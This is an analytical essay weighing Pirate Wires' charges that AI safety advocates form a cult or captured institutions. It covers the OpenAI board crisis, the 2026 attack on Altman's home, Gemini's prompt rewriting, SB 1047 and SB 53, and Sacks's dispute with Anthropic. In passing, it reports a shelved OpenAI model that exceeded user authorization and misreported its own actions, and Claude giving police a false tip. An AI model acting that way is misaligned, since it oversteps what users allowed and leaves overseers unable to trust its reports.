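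Solana calls Toner names such as "decel queen of darkness", but his factual claims about her are sounder. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish that paper, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. He also confirmed the remark that most outraged Solana. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner answered that letting it collapse would be consistent with the mission. Solana's version is stronger, since it has her saying that destroying the company would "fulfill" the mission. A nonprofit that exists to protect humanity from a technology may sometimes have to sacrifice its own company. Sutskever said he could imagine this in extreme circumstances, but that for him the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

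The evidence most awkward for the board is Sutskever's account of its talks with Anthropic. He testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were far more receptive, Toner most of all. He said it was soon dropped because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she hadn't arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. The talks took place after the vote, so they can't show why anyone voted as they did, but they lend some support to Solana's complaint about the directors' links to Anthropic.

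A more modest version of his theory, which doesn't require a cult, is also still plausible. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to worry about an evasive chief executive at an AI company, and less reason to worry about losing a company that investors valued at up to $90 billion. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may well have made them more willing to fire Altman, which would help explain two of the four votes.

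### Microsoft and the safety wheels

Near the end of the essay, Solana criticizes his own side. Silicon Valley had formed a single opinion within hours, and he largely shared it, but the noise made it hard to ask who had designed OpenAI's odd structure or what Microsoft would do with the technology. He had already worried about centralized control in *Chaos*, and here he asks what Microsoft's ownership would mean for censorship and competition, and why nobody seems to care. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he writes. He guesses that a soul-crushing corporation would "probably" be a better owner than well-meaning rationalists, then asks why everyone was cheering.

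The question weakens his argument more than he admits. If conformity and excitement are enough to make a group a cult, then his friends, some of whom had large investments at stake, were also a cult that week, and group psychology doesn't distinguish one side from the other.

He also predicted that if Altman was what he claimed to be, the censorship would fade, "off will come the AI safety wheels", and Altman would probably never lose control again. Altman is still in charge three years later. OpenAI did loosen its content rules, and in February 2025 it rewrote its published guidelines to favor open discussion of controversial subjects. The record on preventing serious harm is mixed. Jan Leike, who led long-term safety research with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never given their team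 the promised fifth of its computing power.

However, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, and could do more complex work with less human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than the previous one in tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and whether it reported honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

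So OpenAI still has at least one working safeguard, long after Toner and McCauley left its board. It isn't clear how much this shows about the company's willingness to give up money for safety, since few customers would want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A purely commercial company might have held the model back too. But the case is evidence against the idea that only a doomsday cult would delay a model over its alignment.

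### The attack on Altman's home

The charge returned in 2026 after an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco. Early on April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Officers said they found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

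His fear of extinction appears to have been real and long-standing. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay he posted online, "A Eulogy for Man", which praises a warrior willing to kill for his ideas. About two years before the attack, he had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him, none an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

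Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and a smaller group, Stop AI, condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member. According to Stop AI, he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after being firmly told that it would.

Some of OpenAI's defenders blamed the movement anyway. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences, according to the NonZero Newsletter. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and held the preachers of an apocalypse cult morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, according to The AI Daily Brief. This case is far from the usual meaning of "cult". In the best-known attack by an actual doomsday cult, the 1995 release of nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, Aum Shinrikyo's leader gave the order and his senior followers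 carried it out. Moreno-Gama seems to have acted alone, after moderators in both groups had told him they wouldn't tolerate talk of violence.

Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, is a harder case for the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly proposed giving up nonviolence, and he then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him that year. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organization, had earlier expelled him from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protests. His case shows that the danger can reach a group's founders and that his colleagues treated a turn to violence as a reason to expel him.

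The AI Daily Brief describes a more careful version of the accusation, from an essay by Jordan Shatal. Shatal asks what moral framework would allow people to do no more than write op-eds if the threat is truly existential. One answer is that murder is wrong whatever the stakes. Another is that killing Altman wouldn't work, because OpenAI and its rivals would carry on without him and the public would turn against anyone who wanted a slowdown. Both answers are sound, but a frightened young man may not reach them on his own, so people who predict extinction have a duty to reject violence clearly and often.

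It doesn't oblige them to stop saying what they believe, and others say it too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Altman is among the industry leaders who have warned that AI could bring mass destruction. Hours after the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". If a warning made the speaker guilty of a listener's crime, Altman would share the guilt for an attack on his own house. The crime also doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

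Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy but mistaken to lump violent groups together with people who want regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring peaceful critics can cause resentment and push a few of them toward violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, gave a similar reason for continuing to protest after the attack: "to give people something other than violence to do".

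## The capture charge: Google's Gemini and California's SB 1047

In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew black and Asian Nazis and left white people out of other historical scenes. Solana interviewed Google employees soon afterward and reported in *Google's Culture of Fear* that political zealots had gained influence over the product. That July, his colleagues made a related charge about California's legislature, where AI safety advocates had helped write SB 1047, a bill that one of them might profit from.

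Both articles allege institutional capture. To prove this, a critic has to show that a group controls the institution's decisions and uses that control for its own ends. Evidence of influence is not enough, because every lobby has some influence.

### How Gemini rewrote its prompts

According to Solana's sources, Gemini passed a request for a picture to a smaller language model, which rewrote it to fit Google's diversity policy before sending it to the image generator. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, a black woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. Google had trained the smaller model on examples from a third model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The image generator checked the rewritten requests against ordinary rules on subjects such as self-harm and children, made the pictures, and checked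 them again before returning them.

A system like this would produce the failure people saw, because if it adds variety to every request, it will do the same for German soldiers of 1943 unless someone has taught it to make exceptions. Google gave a similar explanation that February, saying it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. Solana adds that the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch.

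His most striking claim is harder to assess. When he suggested to someone close to the project that diversity was, in a way, the product, the person agreed and said, "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this." The estimate comes from one anonymous person answering a leading question, and it isn't clear whether "we" means a small team or everyone working on Gemini.

The "safety" in this story is content policy, and the hours spent on it weren't available for testing dangerous abilities.

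Solana's diagnosis is also milder than his subtitle, which blames a "DEI hivemind". He calls the ideology a symptom and thinks the deeper problems are that AI threatens Google's search business and that "nobody's in charge". The Responsible AI team championed the rewriting system and a powerful HR department spread the politics, but only because no leader stopped them. He couldn't identify anyone responsible for the failure. This is closer to neglect than to capture, and he proposes a forceful boss as the cure, perhaps the co-founder Sergey Brin. One senior engineer told him it was impossible to ship good products at Google. The problem was less permanent than it looked, since Google's Gemini models were among the best available by 2025.

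### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman's "cheat sheet" for Pirate Wires readers, explained its terms that July. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent catastrophes, or "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own.

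Developers of these models would have had to protect them from theft, test them for dangerous abilities and be able to shut them down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify every year that they were complying. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the paperwork.

Friedman noted that no existing model was large enough. The biggest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. But the computing power behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. The gap was therefore about half a year of growth, and her forecast that several models would cross the threshold within a year or so was, if anything, cautious.

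She also warned that the new agency could change the thresholds as it saw fit. In the final bill, regulators could change the number of operations but not the $100 million. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and went through it clause by clause in his *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. From then on, coverage would depend on the cost of training. A startup that trained an equally large model for $50 million would have had no duties under the bill, apart from some whistleblower protections.

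### Her objections and the final text

Friedman thought the bill was unlikely to change much more, but four weeks later Wiener amended it heavily. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Most of them appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor.

| Provision | Friedman's account, July 2024 | Final bill |
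|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent such risks |
| Yearly statement | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Customized versions of covered models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the extra training also cost over $10 million |

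The amendments largely settled her complaint about perjury. She had asked, following the computer scientist Andrew Ng, how researchers could swear that a model posed no unreasonable risk when experts disagreed about what harm it could do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake wouldn't have been perjury.

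Friedman hadn't said otherwise. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings also corrects claims that the bill demanded proof of safety and that it applied to small startups, but neither claim appears in Friedman's article. Another disputed claim was that the shutdown rule would put an end to open models, which anyone can download and run. Brookings finds that the bill's wording on this was ambiguous until August. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

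Friedman's worry about unelected regulators is directly relevant to capture. She relayed a policy group's warning that bureaucrats without term limits would have "unilateral power" over AI safety standards. The final bill limited board members to eight consecutive years and barred them from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. It reserved only one of the nine seats for an expert in AI safety, though AI safety advocates might have won more through friendly appointments. Other seats were reserved for the AI industry, the open-source community and academics. Only the attorney general, an elected official, could sue for violations of the safety duties.

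Her complaint about vagueness is stronger. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to CA's AI Bill as it Nears Vote* called the rules "ambiguous", and they were ambiguous on the central question, because the bill didn't specify how small a chance of mass casualties would be reasonable. Each developer would have written its own safety plan, and a court might later have decided whether the developer had taken enough care. Brookings notes that "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent, but those precedents mostly concern kinds of accidents that have happened many times.

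Friedman wrote that a developer might have to report a model for acting without a user's request, whether or not the behavior was harmful. The final bill counted such behavior as a safety incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Claude's false tip to the police in 2026 would almost certainly not have counted as one.

The same amendments limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model, plus damages. Brookings says this change, which Anthropic had requested, significantly weakened the bill.

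### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Two days after the cheat sheet, Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires that Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's main advocates, might have a significant conflict of interest. Most of the connections he described are documented. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the EA funder. The center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, which announced its public launch two weeks after his testimony.

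Gorrell drew three conclusions from these facts. The first was that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin, its lawyer, had said on a podcast that the fund gave technical advice and Wiener's staff made the final decisions. The advice was clearly substantial, since Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, says Hendrycks played a big role in the drafting. But sponsors of California bills often help write them, and this bill had two other sponsors.

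Gorrell also inferred that Gray Swan would profit. Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that companies would still need testing tools to produce evidence for an auditor, and that one of Gray Swan's products could do this. His inference about a future market was reasonable, but he cited no customer or contract to support it. The only sale he reported was to the British government, for about £129,000.

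His weakest inference was his last, that Hendrycks could gain outsized power over the industry by setting safety standards and controlling their enforcement. The bill gave neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan such a role.

Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. It had originally said that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors, which would have let a friendly agency steer business to a friendly company. The error may have come from an older draft of the bill, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists accrediting outside certifiers among the division's duties. The other correction clarified that Wiener had approached the center before it set up the Action Fund, and had then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill.

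The senator sought out the advocates, but people in the movement had also approached him. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator and learned months later that he had taken it seriously.

On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it had no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Alexander later wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected himself in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in Elon Musk's company xAI, which he was advising for $1 a year.

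Hendrycks's divestment is good evidence that Gray Swan's profits weren't his main motive, because he kept supporting the bill after he could no longer share in them. It doesn't show that Gorrell was wrong to raise the issue, since Hendrycks had promoted the bill while his company was privately preparing its launch, and he sold his stake within a week of the article. It also doesn't show how much influence he should have had, because someone with no money at stake can still want power or be mistaken.

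Pirate Wires has treated both having and lacking a financial stake as suspicious. Gorrell distrusted Hendrycks for owning part of a company, while Solana had earlier distrusted OpenAI's directors because he believed they owned no part of OpenAI. Either worry can be fair in a particular case, but applying both means no AI safety advocate can avoid suspicion.

### The interests on the other side

Many of the bill's opponents had far more money at stake. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against it. Meta gives away its models for others to build on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes an open letter in which a coalition including Meta and IBM argued that the bill would penalize companies for doing this. OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did Andreessen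 Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Solana's employer, Founders Fund, also invested in AI.

The closest parallel to Hendrycks is Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the bill's most respected critics. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was among its backers, and a passage Alexander quotes says her op-ed against the bill mentioned none of this. It isn't clear that the bill would have covered World Labs, or that it would have brought Gray Swan any sales. Anyone who thinks Hendrycks needed to disclose his interest should think Li needed to disclose hers.

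Some opponents suspected capture by a different group. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports critics' warnings that regulation could entrench a few rich developers at the expense of startups. But three of those developers, OpenAI, Meta and Google, were trying to stop the bill.

Alexander found that the bill's defeat had little visible effect on share prices. On the first trading day afterwards, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at one in three, so the veto should have raised these shares by about a third of the loss investors expected the law to cause. If they had expected a 3 percent loss, the shares should have gained an extra 1 percent. Ordinary daily price movements could have masked a smaller effect, and share prices are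 little guide to how the law would have affected open-source developers, but investors evidently didn't expect a disaster for the big companies.

The advocates shaped the bill but did not control the legislature. They had to accept weaker enforcement, and lawmakers had their own reasons to vote yes. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, but the governor vetoed it.

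### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of their use. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to basic functions of a large system and might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He called for rules based on evidence but rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and said California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He didn't mention Hendrycks or capture.

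Alexander thinks these reasons were a pretext. Opponents had demanded that the bill leave small models alone, and supporters had gladly agreed, so hardly anyone wanted the regulation of small models that Newsom said was missing. Alexander suspects the influence of Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. He admits that he doesn't fully understand Conway's motives. Like Gorrell, he infers a purpose from a documented connection.

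Newsom then asked Li and other experts to advise on a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) says that the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says that companies must report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days and that the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown rule and compulsory audits. Its listed sponsors include Encode and the economic security group that backed SB 1047, but not the Action Fund.

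Li and the other leaders of the working group welcomed SB 53 as a step toward "trust but verify". Her support suggests that she had objected to particular provisions of SB 1047, not to regulation in general. Similarly, Hendrycks's divestment suggests that he wasn't motivated by money.

Critics who saw SB 1047 as a first step toward slowing AI down can point to a request Wiener and other state lawmakers made in 2026. According to Capitol Releases, they urged the leading laboratories to negotiate a shared agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. They made the request openly, and the agreement would bind only the companies that joined it.

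### Sacks and Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

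Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the claims and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Hoffman had been an influential opponent of SB 1047.

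In ordinary regulatory capture, an established company gets rules that keep out new competitors. SB 53 is poorly suited to that, because its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes almost every startup. Anthropic could still benefit less obviously, because SB 53 turns promises that leading laboratories had already made into law. Careful companies have to change little, while careless ones face more pressure. Whether that is capture or good policy depends on whether the promised precautions are worth taking.

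In 2023 Solana had accused OpenAI's directors of believing in doom so sincerely that they would wreck a valuable company, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to help itself. A sincere company can also profit from its warnings, so one test of its motives is whether it supports rules that constrain it. Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, but in June 2024 Amodei had called the kind of regulation in SB 1047 premature, and the company then won the amendment limiting fines.
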